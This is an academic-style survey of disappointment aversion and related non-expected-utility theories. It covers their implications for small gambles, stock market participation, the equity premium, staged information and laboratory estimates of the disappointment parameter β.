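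A person with linear utility accepts an even chance of losing $100 or winning G only if G is above 100(1 + β). If β is 1, she needs more than $200, and if β is 0.18, she refuses the gamble when G is $110. Many people would also refuse that gamble, and their caution seems harmless.

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that refusing a small favorable bet can have extreme implications under expected utility. Someone who turns down a 50-50 chance to lose $100 or win $110 must get less utility from the next $110 than from the last $100. On average, a dollar of the gain is therefore worth less than 10/11 as much to her as a dollar of the loss. If she would refuse the bet at every level of wealth across a $20,000 range, this drop repeats about 95 times, once every $210, and a dollar at the top of the range is worth less than 1/8,700 of a dollar at the bottom.

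Safra and Segal (2006), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, work out how someone who refuses a small bet at every wealth level in a $20,000 range would treat larger bets. At the bottom of that range, she would turn down an even chance of losing $3,450 or winning $10 million. She would also refuse to pay four cents for a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning $10 million. Safra and Segal use a $20,000 range to answer economists who had defended expected utility by doubting that anyone would refuse the small bet over Rabin's much wider range of wealth.

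Gul's model avoids this problem because the kink moves with the person's wealth. She can dislike small losses at every level of wealth without finding extra money nearly worthless once she is $20,000 richer. Safra and Segal give the example of a person with linear utility and a β of 1. She refuses an even bet that risks $100 to win less than $200, but she accepts any even bet, however large, whose prize is more than twice the possible loss.

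A disappointment-averse investor can refuse a small favourable bet and still accept a large one, even when his utility function is curved. Ang and colleagues consider an investor with $10,000, a relative risk aversion of 2 and a disappointment aversion coefficient (β) of 0.18. He refuses an even bet on losing $100 or winning $110, but would pay $3,664 to enter an even bet on losing $1,000 or winning $25,000. An expected utility maximiser needs a relative risk aversion of about 10 to refuse the small bet. With that much risk aversion, he would also pay about $280 to avoid an even bet that risked $1,000, even if the prize were more than $1 million.

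But these people all start from safe wealth. Suppose someone with linear utility and a β of 1 will have either $10,000 or $30,000 next year, with equal chances. Her prospects are worth $16,667 to her. If she adds the toss that loses $100 or wins $110, her possible outcomes become $9,900, $10,110, $29,900 and $30,110. The toss doesn't move any outcome across her reference point, so it raises the value of her prospects by its average, $5, and she accepts it. She shows no first-order risk aversion to the toss because her wealth was already far from certain.

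Most people's wealth is uncertain in some such way. If they still refuse the toss after taking that uncertainty into account, β can't be the reason. The curvature of utility would have to explain the refusal, and Rabin's problem would return. Safra and Segal propose extending the problem to theories with kinks in this way, and their 2008 version concludes that Rabin's argument applies to non-expected utility theories in general.

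A defender of the model can reply that people judge the toss by itself and ignore the rest of their finances. That is probably true of many people, and the model then predicts again that they refuse the toss. But Gul's reference point becomes the value of whichever part of her life a person happens to be considering, and the model doesn't specify where one part ends and the next begins.

### Holding no shares

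An investor who puts a small amount into shares gains or loses in proportion to x, the return on shares minus the return on a safe bond. For small holdings we can treat utility as a straight line. The first dollar in shares is worth investing only if

E[x⁺] > (1 + β) E[(−x)⁺]

A disappointment averse investor with ordinary diminishing marginal utility buys shares only if their average gain over the bond is more than 1 + β times their average shortfall. Otherwise she holds none, even if their expected return is well above the bond's. She doesn't bet against them either, since that would be risky and have a negative expected return. An expected utility maximiser with smooth utility always buys some shares when their expected return is higher than the bond's, because the risk of a tiny holding is negligible.

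The condition for staying out of shares depends on neither the investor's wealth nor the curvature of her utility. Ang and colleagues, who write A for 1/(1 + β), prove this and apply it to American data for 1926 to 1998, when shares returned 10.6% a year on average and Treasury bills 4.1%. In their simplest illustration, shares either beat bills by 35% over a year or trail them by 15.5%, with equal chances. The ratio of gains to shortfalls is about 2.26, so anyone with a β above 1.26 holds no shares. An expected utility maximiser facing the same outcomes would need a relative risk aversion of 33.7 just to cut her holding to 5%.

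The more realistic version of their model uses a one-quarter horizon. The expected return over a quarter is smaller relative to the swings in price, and the critical β falls to 0.66.

| β | Share of wealth in stocks, relative risk aversion 2 | Share of wealth in stocks, relative risk aversion 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 37% |
| 0.18 | 63% | 25% |
| 0.33 | 40% | 16% |
| 0.54 | 14% | 5% |
| 0.66 or more | 0% | 0% |

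Modest differences in β can therefore explain why some people hold mostly shares while others hold none. The percentages are uncertain because even 73 years of data don't give a precise estimate of the average return on shares. The standard errors are about 27 percentage points in the middle column and 11 in the last.

Ang and colleagues put the critical β at about 1.78 with a realistic spread of annual returns. When they later re-estimate their quarterly model for investors who adjust their holdings once a year, the critical β is only 0.77. These figures are hard to reconcile because they come from the same data and the condition above depends only on the distribution of returns.

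In another version, interest rates help to predict share returns. An investor with a relative risk aversion of 2 and a β of 0.18 puts 64% of her wealth in shares when the interest rate is 3.9%, 37% when it is 8.2% and 12% when it is 12.1%. Higher rates leave a smaller premium on shares to make up for disappointment. No single level of ordinary risk aversion reproduces these choices, because an expected utility maximiser would have to be infinitely risk averse to hold no shares at the highest rates. However, the link between interest rates and share returns was not statistically significant over the full period, so these results are better evidence of how the model works than of what investors should do.

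Ang and colleagues show that an investor who follows the original form of prospect theory, with the safe return on her wealth as her reference point, does best to hold either none of the risky asset or an unlimited amount. Doubling a holding doubles every gain and loss, so if a small holding is attractive, a larger one is always better. Gul's model avoids this result when utility is curved over total wealth, because large holdings eventually put too much of that wealth at risk.

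Disappointment aversion is one possible reason people stay out of the stock market. Fixed costs of investing would also deter them, and so would doubts about the odds, as Ang and colleagues acknowledge. Fixed costs can explain why richer people are more likely to own shares, but in Gul's model becoming richer never leads a person to buy her first share, because the condition for buying doesn't depend on wealth.

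The no-shares result holds only if the investor's other wealth is safe or she judges her investments separately from everything else. If her salary may rise or fall, she is not at the kink, so she should hold at least a few shares if their returns are unrelated to her salary.

Recent general methods don't handle the kink. In *Risk and Monotone Comparative Statics Without Independence*, Raymond and Song (2026) give conditions under which people who violate independence invest more in a risky asset as they grow wealthier. Their method requires smooth preferences, and they note that some preferences satisfying betweenness are not smooth.

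### Moving the threshold away from certainty

Routledge and Zin (2003), in *Generalized Disappointment Aversion and Asset Prices*, respond to a version of the same difficulty. Economists often model share prices with a single investor who owns the whole economy, and the whole economy is never free of risk. A kink at certainty then has little effect on prices. Routledge and Zin move the kink by counting an outcome as disappointing only if it is below a fraction δ of the certainty equivalent μ:

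u(μ) = E[u(x)] − β E[(u(δμ) − u(x))⁺]

When δ is 1, this is Gul's model. Suppose instead that δ is 0.8, β is 1 and every dollar is worth the same to a person with $100. An even chance of winning or losing $10 leaves her with at least $90, which is above her threshold of $80, so she doesn't mind the risk. If the stake is $30, losing leaves her with $70, and she would pay up to $3.57 to avoid the bet. In Gul's model, she would pay up to $3.33 to avoid the $10 bet and up to $10 to avoid the $30 bet.

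The change removes much of the model's answer to Rabin's critique. If someone has $10,000 and a δ of 0.8, the model needs a smooth, curved utility function to explain why she refuses to risk losing $100 to win $110, unless she judges the bet separately from her wealth.

A movable threshold lets caution vary with the state of the economy. American shares returned about 7% a year and bonds 0.8%, although total consumption was so steady that investors should have needed little reward for the risk. Economists call this the *equity premium puzzle*. Angelo Melino and Alan Yang worked out what investors would have to be like to produce these returns in a simple economy that alternates between low and high growth. After adjusting for the probabilities, investors would have to value a dollar in a low-growth year 7.6 times as much as one in a high-growth year if growth is low now, but only 1.2 times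 as much if growth is high now. They would therefore have to be very cautious in recessions and almost indifferent to risk in expansions.

With the standard figures for growth, none of Routledge and Zin's models can do this. Under the best-fitting parameters, shares earn about two percentage points more than bonds in both Gul's model and theirs.

They then make low-growth years slightly rarer, which makes growth a little more variable after good years than after bad ones. They report that their model then matches the target returns exactly, including a premium of eight points, with a δ of 0.93 and a β of 1.61. Gul's model still gives a premium of only about 2.5 points. Investors are disappointed by returns on shares below about −6.1%. The worst return is −7.7% starting from a recession and −6%, just above the threshold, starting from an expansion, so it disappoints investors only in a recession.

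These figures don't satisfy the model's equation, though. In a recession, shares return −7.7% with a probability of 0.316 and 34.2% otherwise. With a δ of 0.93 and a β of 1.61, that gamble is equivalent to a sure return of 14%, but in the model it should be equivalent to the bond's 1%. At this δ, that would take a β of about 38. A movable threshold can clearly make caution rise in recessions, but this calibration doesn't show that moderate disappointment aversion is enough to explain the premium.

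Later work has applied disappointment aversion to a wider range of assets. The model in Delikouras (2017), *Where's the Kink?*, explains 95% of the differences in average returns between groups of shares sorted by company size and by the ratio of book value to market price. It explains more than 80% for shares, bonds and commodity futures together. Despite this close fit, we can't tell from average returns whether investors are avoiding disappointment or simply dislike losing money when consumption is low.

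### The mirror image for elation seekers

When β is negative, the premium hβ/(2 + β) is negative too, so an elation seeker would pay to take a fair bet. If β is −1/2 and utility is linear, an even chance of winning or losing $30 is worth $10 to her. She would also accept an even chance of losing $100 or winning any amount above $50.

This taste for small bets persists even with diminishing marginal utility. The attraction of a fair bet grows in proportion to the stake h, while the disadvantage from diminishing marginal utility grows with h², so the attraction is larger when the stake is small enough. Take someone with $10,000, a relative risk aversion of 2 and a β of −0.15. She accepts every fair coin toss for less than about $811 and refuses larger ones. With a β of −1/2, she accepts stakes up to a third of her wealth.

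An elation seeker will also accept some slightly unfair bets. On a European roulette wheel, 18 of the 37 numbers are red, and a bet on red pays even money. Anyone with a β below about −0.05 will take that bet for small stakes.

Elation seekers show the reverse of the common ratio effect when the two options are close enough in value. With linear utility and a β of −1/2, an elation seeker values an 80% chance of $4,000 at $3,556, so she prefers it to a sure $3,500. When we divide both chances by four, she values the 25% chance of $3,500 at $1,400 and the 20% chance of $4,000 at $1,333, so she now prefers the chance at the smaller prize.

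An elation seeker buys some shares even if their expected return is slightly below the bond's. With the quarterly returns in Ang and colleagues' model, an elation seeker with a β of −1/2 would rather make a small bet against the stock market than stay out of it, although she would prefer to bet on it. These predictions, like the opposite ones for disappointment aversion, weaken when the rest of her wealth is uncertain.

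### People who gamble and insure

Many people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. The next table shows the most that two people with linear utility would pay for each.

| | Fair price | β = 1 | β = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover against a 1% chance of losing $100 | $1 | $1.98 | $0.50 |
| Ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100 | $1 | $0.50 | $1.98 |

A positive β makes a person overpay for insurance but not for lottery tickets, because it raises the weight on an unlikely loss and lowers the weight on an unlikely win. A negative β has the opposite effects, so no single value of β makes her overpay for both. Diminishing marginal utility doesn't help, since it makes lottery tickets even less attractive.

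*Increasing* marginal utility does help. Suppose utility is the square of dollars and β is 3. Someone with no other money then values the ticket at about $5. If she has $100 and a 1% chance of losing it, she will pay up to $1.96 to insure against the loss. With these numbers, she prefers a chance of winning to its average payout when the chance is below 1/3, and the average payout when it is above 1/3.

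An earlier version of *Why Stocks May Disappoint*, by Ang and colleagues, described Gul's preferences as consistent with people who like lottery-type gambles but dislike shares. Gul's preferences can produce that combination, but the portfolio results above assume diminishing marginal utility, and under that assumption a disappointment averse person never buys a lottery ticket at a fair price or worse. Explaining such a purchase with Gul's model requires assuming that each extra dollar is worth more to the buyer than the last, which is hard to believe of most people who play the lottery. A theory in which people overweight unlikely wins as well as unlikely losses can explain both preferences without increasing marginal utility.

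## When uncertainty resolves in stages

In the choices considered so far, the person picks an act and then learns its outcome all at once. Many real risks resolve gradually. A patient waits for one test result and then another, and an investor can check her balance every day. If intermediate results can disappoint, the value of an act depends on its outcomes, their probabilities, and how the news arrives.

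### Act X in two steps

Act X, which gives utility 0, 60 or 120 with equal chances, is worth 45 to someone with a β of 1. Suppose she first learns whether the outcome is 0, and learns the exact outcome later. To value this version, we work backwards. If the outcome isn't 0, she has an even chance of 60 or 120. The worse outcome gets a weight of 2/3, so this gamble is worth 80 to her. At the start, she has a 1/3 chance of 0 and a 2/3 chance of a gamble worth 80. Each of these gets a weight of 1/2, so the two-stage version is worth 40.

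The loss of 5 comes from the middle outcome. When she learns the result all at once, 60 elates her because it is above her reference point of 45. When she learns it in two stages, she can get 60 only after good news has raised her reference point to 80, so 60 disappoints her.

| What she hears first | Value at β = 1 | Value at β = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, or nothing | 45 | 75 |
| Whether the outcome is 60 | 44 | 76 |
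| Whether the outcome is 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Whether the outcome is 120 | 40 | 80 |

She loses little from hearing whether the outcome is 60, because a "no" leaves her with an even chance of 0 or 120, which is worth 40, close to the value she started with. Betweenness implies that she loses nothing from a message that leaves the value of her prospects unchanged. The elation seeker in the last column gains from all of these messages.

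### The link with the Allais paradox

In *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, Dillenberger (2010) studies people who always prefer to hear everything at once. He assumes that they value later stages by their certainty equivalents, as in the table, and don't mind whether a single announcement comes early or late. He proves that, under these assumptions, a person prefers to hear everything at once exactly when she satisfies negative certainty independence. This condition says that mixing both options with the same lottery may switch her choice from a sure option to a risky one, but not the reverse.

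With β at 1, a sure 80 is as good as an even chance of 60 or 120. If we add a 1/3 chance of getting 0 instead, the sure 80 becomes worth 40, while the even chance becomes X, which is worth 45. Someone would therefore choose a sure 81 over the even chance, but switch to the even chance once both options carried a 1/3 chance of 0. This is the Allais pattern. The two-stage value can't be higher than the one-stage value because working backwards replaces each later lottery with a sure amount, which loses more value than the lottery does when mixed with other outcomes.

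In Gul's model, a person with a β of zero or more always prefers a single announcement, and one with a β of zero or less always prefers gradual news. Other theories of disappointment give mixed answers. A disappointment averse person who compares each outcome with every other dislikes tossing a coin to decide between the gamble X and a sure amount she values equally, so she would rather hear the result of the toss first. Dillenberger proves that someone who follows rank-dependent utility and always prefers a single announcement must maximise expected utility.

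A disappointment averse person may refuse useful information. Suppose hearing "the outcome isn't 0" would let her take an action that adds c to both remaining outcomes. The act would then be worth (80 + c)/2, so she would rather not hear the message unless c is above 10. She has no such reason to refuse complete information. Dillenberger proves that people prefer a single announcement if and only if they always find complete information at least as good as any partial information. His example is a student who wants to know her final grade as soon as possible but would rather wait than learn her mark question by question.

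Gradual news can greatly reduce the value of a bet. Suppose someone with a β of 1 and linear utility wins $100 if heads outnumber tails in an odd number of coin tosses. Her chance of winning is 1/2 however many tosses there are. If she watches every toss, she gives tails a weight of 2/3 each time. The bet is then worth $33 to her with one toss, $26 with three, $14 with nine and $4 with 25. Dillenberger proves more generally that any lottery can be split into stages that bring its value as close as we like to that of its worst prize. It is hard to believe that anyone would pay only $4 for the 25-toss bet. The calculation assumes that her reference point adjusts fully after every toss, and people probably don't treat every small piece of news as a fresh result.

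Experiments suggest that frequent feedback makes people more cautious. Dillenberger cites a 2005 study by Charles Bellemare and colleagues in which each participant chose in advance a single amount to invest in each of three periods. Those who knew they would learn the result of every draw invested significantly less than those who would learn only the final total. Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters had found a similar effect among students in 1997, and Michael Haigh and John List later found a stronger one among professional traders. But loss aversion could also explain these results, if people judge each draw separately against the status quo, so the evidence that feedback matters is stronger than the evidence that disappointment is the reason.

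Dillenberger's theorem makes evidence about the Allais paradox relevant to the theory too. In a 1989 experiment by John Conlisk, 119 of 236 people violated expected utility, and only 16 of them made the switch that negative certainty independence rules out. For losses, however, the common pattern is the reverse, as Dillenberger acknowledges. If his other assumptions hold, people who show that pattern should prefer to learn about some losses gradually.

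Dillenberger also suggests that gradual resolution could help explain why people buy expensive insurance on small items. He quotes a newspaper example in which a shop insures a $90 phone for $1.70 a week, when the fair price is about $9 a year. But even if the buyer considers one week at a time, the premium is still almost ten times the fair price. A β of 1 only about doubles what she will pay to cover a rare loss, so she would need a β of about 9 to buy this insurance.

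### Attitudes that change with experience

In these calculations, β stays the same whatever has already happened. In *Disappointment Cycles*, Dillenberger and Rozen (2010) let β depend on the person's history. After a disappointment, she becomes more risk averse and lowers her threshold for elation, while an elation has the opposite effects.

Suppose a disappointment raises β to 2 and an elation lowers it to 1/2, and the person then faces an act that gives 0, 40 or 120 with equal chances.

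| Previous result | β | Value of the act | An outcome of 40 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointing | 2 | 32 | elating |
| Elating | 1/2 | 45 | disappointing |

Her chance of being elated next is 2/3 after a disappointment but only 1/3 after an elation. Disappointment and elation therefore tend to alternate, even though the odds of each outcome stay the same. This tendency depends on some outcomes lying between the two thresholds. If the middle outcome were 60 instead of 40, it would elate her in both cases.

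Dillenberger and Rozen derive the direction of these changes from a requirement of consistency. Whether a first result is disappointing depends on what the rest of the act is worth, which depends on the attitude that the result produces. Suppose a coin toss gives her either a sure 40 or the act in the table. The act is worth 45 to her if she regards getting it as good news and 32 if she regards it as bad news. Since 45 is better than the sure 40 and 32 is worse, both views are consistent. They connect cases like this, where either view is possible, with optimism and pessimism.

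Now suppose that disappointment made her less risk averse and elation made her more so. The act would be worth only 32 if she regarded it as good news and 45 if she regarded it as bad news. Neither view would be consistent, so the model couldn't value the coin toss.

Similar reasoning explains why early outcomes matter most. An outcome of 40 is disappointing after an elation and elating after a disappointment. If the later result affected her attitude more than the earlier one, good news could leave her more cautious than bad news would, and so make the rest of the act worth less. To rule this out, a disappointment followed by an elation must leave her at least as risk averse as an elation followed by a disappointment. The published version, *History-dependent risk attitude* (2015), proves that the model is equivalent to two properties: people are more risk averse after disappointment than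 after elation, and early outcomes affect their risk attitude more than later ones.

The proof shows what a consistent person of this kind must be like, but not whether real people are like this. A gambler who raises his stakes to win back a loss, for example, does the opposite of what the model predicts.

### Keeping to a plan

A person whose reference point moves may also change her mind. Suppose a game has a 75% chance of ending with nothing. Otherwise, she can take $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000. Suppose every dollar is worth the same to her, each dollar by which a payout falls short of the average takes away 50 cents of value, and elation adds nothing. Before the game, she values a plan to gamble at $480 and a plan to take the sure money at $469, so she plans to gamble. But if she survives the first round and thinks about the choice afresh, the gamble is worth $2,880 to her, and she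 takes the $3,000.

Loomes and Sugden argue that choices shaped by disappointment can still be rational and *dynamically consistent*, meaning that people carry out their plans. In their theory, disappointment comes from comparing the outcome with a prior expectation. Our player expected her plan to yield $800 on average. If she still has that expectation when she makes her choice, losing the gamble leaves her $800 short of it, whereas someone who started afresh would expect $3,200 and fall short by that amount. The gamble is then worth $3,120 to her, and she goes ahead with it. Her lower expectation leads her to choose differently from someone who is simply offered the same two options.

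This defence works well when the stages are minutes apart. If they are several months apart, a player who has survived the first round will probably begin to count on more than $800. She can still be consistent by predicting what she will want later. Dillenberger's decision makers do this by working backwards, but this means they have to care about how news arrives.

### Investors who can revise their plans

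*Dynamic portfolio selection under generalized disappointment aversion* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an investor who cares about her wealth on a fixed future date and can trade at any moment until then. It uses Routledge and Zin's model, in which an outcome disappoints only if it falls below δ times the value of the prospect. That value changes as markets move, and the threshold for disappointment changes with it, so the plan that looks best today may no longer look best next month.

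Earlier work handled this in different ways. According to Liang and colleagues, Yoon (2009) finds the best plan from today's point of view and ignores the investor's later wish to abandon it. Ang and colleagues work backwards from the final date, but the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of periods, so they switch to a simpler version. In that version, each period's certainty equivalent depends only on the next period's, which matches Gul's definition only in the next-to-last period.

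Liang and colleagues instead look for an *intra-personal equilibrium*, an approach that dates to a 1955 paper by Robert Strotz. It treats the investor at each moment as a separate player. A plan is an equilibrium if no player would gain by briefly departing from it when all later players follow it.

Their main result for Gul's model, where δ is 1, is that the only equilibrium is to hold no shares, for any β above zero and any utility function. The proof covers plans that fix the holdings at each date in advance, whatever the market does. Just before the final date, almost all the investor's wealth is settled, so she is at the kink, where even small risks are unattractive. If she will hold nothing then, her wealth is also settled a moment earlier, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier date, back to the start.

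Short periods matter because price swings shrink more slowly than average returns as the period gets shorter. Suppose the annual return on shares minus that on bonds is normally distributed, with a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 20%. An investor who considers one year at a time stays out of shares if her β is above about 1.1. The threshold falls to about 0.46 if she considers a quarter at a time and to about 0.05 if she considers a day at a time.

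This weakens the earlier explanation of why some people own shares and others don't. Modest differences in β separated the two groups when decisions were quarterly, but with continuous trading even a β of 0.01 keeps an investor out. Moving the threshold away from certainty, by setting δ to a value other than 1, avoids this result. Liang and colleagues find that investors then hold some shares whenever the expected return differs from the bond's. Under a standard form of utility, they hold less than expected utility would recommend, and in the numerical results their holdings fall as β rises.

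### Hopes before the result

People can also enjoy the time before a result. In *Optimal choice and beliefs with ex ante savoring and ex post disappointment*, Gollier and Muermann (2009) describe a runner who spends three months training for a marathon. If he is optimistic, he can enjoy the prospect of success while he trains, but he risks disappointment on the day. A pessimistic runner has a gloomier three months but is more likely to be pleasantly surprised.

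In their model, a person chooses an act and then settles on an anticipated payoff y, somewhere between the act's worst and best outcomes. She picks the y that maximises

s·U(y, y) + E[U(x, y)]

Here U(x, y) is the utility of outcome x to someone who anticipated y, and s is the strength of her anticipatory feelings. The first part is the pleasure of looking forward to y. The second is her average satisfaction afterwards, which falls as y rises.

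To simplify the trade-off for act X, suppose she values each outcome at face value, less one unit for every unit by which it falls short of her hope, y. Raising y by one unit then adds s beforehand but reduces the value she can expect from the outcome by the probability that it falls short of y. That probability is 1/3 for hopes up to 60 and 2/3 for hopes between 60 and 120. She therefore hopes for 0 if s is below 1/3, for 60 if s is between 1/3 and 2/3, and for 120 if s is above 2/3.

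Gollier and Muermann expect s to be larger when the wait is longer, because people have more time to enjoy the prospect. If so, people will lower their hopes as the result approaches. Gollier and Muermann cite several experiments in which people did this when the result was near and mattered to them personally.

News can raise satisfaction in Gollier and Muermann's model. With s at 1/2, the person hopes for 60, and her total satisfaction from X averages 70. If she hears whether the outcome is 0 before she settles her hopes, the average rises to 80, because she can use the message to choose them. In Dillenberger's model, the same message lowered the value of X from 45 to 40 for someone with a β of 1. That person already has a reference point when the message arrives, so bad news hurts and good news raises the standard for what follows.

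Their model can also produce the Allais paradox. In their numerical example, someone with a sure $1 million anticipates all of it. With the gamble that has a 1% chance of paying nothing, she anticipates about $860,000. With either of the gambles that have only a small chance of winning, she anticipates less than $30,000, so winning nothing would hardly disappoint her and she is willing to try for the larger prize.

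Higher hopes make a bad result more disappointing, so Gollier and Muermann's investor takes less risk than an expected utility maximiser. Unlike Gul's investor, she always buys some shares if their expected return is higher than the bond's, because her utility has no kink. Under one standard form of utility, investors who savour the future more put less money into shares.

In the model, the person has to believe her hopeful forecast well enough to enjoy it, while using the true odds to work out how disappointed she is likely to be. Gollier and Muermann accept that this involves some cognitive dissonance. Holding both views is easier to imagine when the act is already chosen, as it is in their model, because her hopes can then no longer lead her into a bad choice.

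## Measuring the asymmetry in laboratory choices

These predictions all take β as given. Measuring β is harder, because diminishing marginal utility and disappointment aversion can both make a person accept less than a bet's average payoff in exchange for the bet. An experimenter has to separate the weight on shortfalls from the curvature of the utility function, and then check whether the same weight describes other choices.

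### One bet that reveals β

Bellini and colleagues prove that a single bet is enough once we know which outcome lies halfway in utility between two others. Call the better outcome x, the worse one y, and the halfway outcome m. The experimenter looks for an event F such that a bet giving x if F happens, and y otherwise, is exactly as good as m. In Gul's model, the weight on x must then be one half:

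P(F) / (1 + β(1 − P(F))) = 1/2

Solving for β gives

β = (2P(F) − 1) / (1 − P(F))

If the bet matches the midpoint when the chance of winning is 2/3, β is (1/3)/(1/3) = 1. If it matches at a chance of 1/3, β is (−1/3)/(2/3) = −1/2. For an expected utility maximiser, the chance is exactly 1/2 and β is 0. So β is positive when P(F) is above one half and negative when it is below. In Gul's model, P(F) does not depend on the experimenter's choice of x and y.

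The experimenter still has to find a midpoint without knowing the person's utility function. Bellini and colleagues do this with three fair coin tosses. The person first states the sure outcome z that is as good as a toss between x and y. She then states z₊, which is as good as a toss between x and z, and z₋, which is as good as a toss between z and y. The outcome z lies exactly halfway in utility between z₊ and z₋. The table shows the answers of two people with linear utility when x is $90 and y is $0.

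| | β = 1 | β = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| z, as good as a toss between $90 and $0 | $30 | $60 |
| z₊, as good as a toss between $90 and z | $50 | $80 |
| z₋, as good as a toss between z and $0 | $10 | $40 |
| Chance of z₊ (otherwise z₋) that is as good as z | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The method works for any utility function. Let a be the weight a person puts on the better side of a coin toss, and set the utility of x to 1 and of y to 0. Then z has utility a, z₊ has utility a + (1 − a)a, and z₋ has utility a². The utilities of z₊ and z₋ average to a for any value of a.

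Small errors in a person's answer change the estimate of β considerably, though. If her true P(F) is 2/3, her β appears to be about 1.5 when she answers five percentage points too high and about 0.6 when she answers five points too low.

### Whether one β fits every probability

Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt applied a similar idea to data from two earlier experiments, and measured β at five points instead of one. In the first experiment, 40 French economics students chose between money gambles. The experimenter began with a 2/3 chance of 1,000 francs (about €150) and otherwise 500 francs, then replaced the 500 with nothing and looked for the larger prize that made up for the loss. Repeating this from each new prize produced a series of seven amounts. Each step in the series adds the same utility because it makes up for the same loss at the same odds.

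The experimenter then took each amount between the ends of the ladder and found the chance of the top prize, with the bottom prize otherwise, that was exactly as good. If f is the amount's height on the ladder, from 0 to 1, and p is the matching chance, then

β = (p − f) / (f(1 − p))

At the middle rung, where f is 1/2, this is the formula from Bellini and colleagues. The same students also answered questions about losses. Those questions were hypothetical, but for gains, one student would play some of the chosen gambles for real money.

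In the second experiment, Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt asked 51 Spanish economics students to imagine having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and to choose between treatments that gave different numbers of years to live. They left out two students and measured β at fixed chances of the better outcome, from 10% to 90%.

The table shows the share of people with a β above zero. The other people had a β of zero or below.

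| Chance of the better outcome | Lowest | Second lowest | Middle | Second highest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money gains | 37.5% | 57.5% | 75% | 90% | 97.5% |
| Money losses | 5% | 22.5% | 40% | 52.5% | 72.5% |
| Years of life | 4.2% | 25.6% | 74.5% | 83.7% | 91.3% |

At the midpoint, a quarter of the students were not disappointment averse about gains, and 60% were not about losses. Most people seem to switch between elation seeking and disappointment aversion as the odds change, so neither figure is the share of elation seekers in the group. Almost everyone who faced a 10% chance of a longer life behaved like an elation seeker, and almost everyone who faced a 90% chance behaved like a disappointment averter.

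Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt reject a constant β for all three kinds of outcome, with p-values below 0.001. They also reject expected utility. Their explanation is that people don't count on an unlikely success, so missing it hardly disappoints them, whereas they do count on a likely one.

That explanation fits the idea of disappointment well, but Gul's model still can't produce the pattern. Of the disappointment theories Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt considered, only Loomes and Sugden's could, because it lets feelings grow faster than the gap between outcome and expectation. They tried to repair Gul's model by letting β rise exponentially with the chance of elation. With their median estimates for gains, β rises from about 0.1 at a 10% chance to 3.2 at a 90% chance. The repaired model fitted well for losses and years of life, but less well for gains.

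A changing β matters in practice. Doctors sometimes measure how bad back pain is by asking patients what chance of full health, with death as the only other outcome, would be as good as living with the pain. If a patient says 90%, then on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health, living with the pain has a utility of 0.9 under expected utility and about 0.82 in Gul's model with a β of 1. If β depends on the odds, a doctor who wants to correct for disappointment can't estimate β from a gamble with a 50% chance and apply it to a 90% chance.

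### Disappointment or distorted probabilities

Psychologists and economists usually call the pattern in the table inverse S-shaped probability weighting. People overweight small chances and underweight large ones, so they react strongly when something impossible becomes possible or when something likely becomes certain. If a person weighted probabilities this way but felt no disappointment, an experimenter who assumed Gul's model would infer a different β at each probability.

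| Chance of the better outcome | 10% | 50% | 65% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight she gives it | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| β the experimenter infers | −0.53 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 2.7 |

In the coin-toss procedure, she would need a 65% chance to match the midpoint, which gives a β of 0.86. Her answers would appear to fit Gul's model, since her coin tosses also all carry the same weight. One measurement therefore can't establish disappointment aversion, because it measures it only in a person we already know follows Gul's model.

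Measuring choices at several probabilities helps distinguish Gul's model from probability weighting only when the weighting curve is one that Gul's model cannot reproduce. With two outcomes, each β has a matching weighting curve that implies the same choices. O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, note that several reference-dependent theories make predictions similar, and sometimes equivalent, to those of probability weighting.

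Varying the stakes is one way to separate Loomes and Sugden's theory from probability weighting, even with two outcomes. In the earlier example, where elation and disappointment are half the square of the gap, a 10% chance of utility 1 is worth 0.136 of the prize. If the prize has utility 2 instead, the same chance is worth 0.172 of it, because the elation has more than doubled. The fraction stays the same under probability weighting and in Gul's model, so evidence that it changes would count against both.

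To separate Gul's model from probability weighting, we need bets with at least three outcomes. The person in the last table values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $42. Suppose a coin toss decides whether she gets that bet or a sure $42. She then has a 25% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $42 and a 25% chance of nothing. Under probability weighting, if she gives a 25% chance a weight of 0.29 and a 75% chance a weight of 0.57, the mixture is worth about $41 to her. Under Gul's model, which satisfies betweenness, it must be worth $42. The difference is only a little over a dollar, which is easily hidden by noise in people's answers.

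### Dividing money between two accounts

Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007), in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, collected many more choices from each person than most earlier experimenters had. Each of 93 students and staff at Berkeley decided 50 times how to divide money between tokens in two accounts. The computer then picked one account at random, and the tokens in the other were worth nothing. In some sessions the accounts were equally likely to be picked, and in others the odds were 2 to 1. Token prices changed each round, so a person could usually get more tokens on average by accepting some risk.

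Putting equal numbers of tokens in both accounts gives a certain payoff. A disappointment averse person, whose preferences have a kink at certainty, should do this over a range of prices. If the accounts are equally likely to pay out and β is 1, she holds equal amounts whenever neither token costs more than twice as much as the other. An expected utility maximiser with smooth utility holds exactly equal amounts only when the prices are equal. So a cluster of safe choices at unequal prices suggests a kink.

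Most people chose consistently enough for such an analysis. Choi and colleagues scored each person on how closely their choices matched those of someone maximising a utility function, with 1 as a perfect score. Most subjects scored much higher than 25,000 simulated people who chose at random. The simulated scores averaged 0.60, and none exceeded 0.95. After dropping nine people who scored below 0.80 and four who followed special rules, they estimated preferences for 80 people and found a kink for 56 of them, or 70%.

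The estimated size of the kink depends heavily on the assumed form of the utility function. The next table gives the estimates of β from the sessions with equally likely accounts, first with utility as a power function of money and then as an exponential function.

| | Power utility | Exponential utility |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 0.18 | 0 |
| 75th percentile | 0.48 | 0.07 |
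| 95th percentile | 1.88 | 0.93 |

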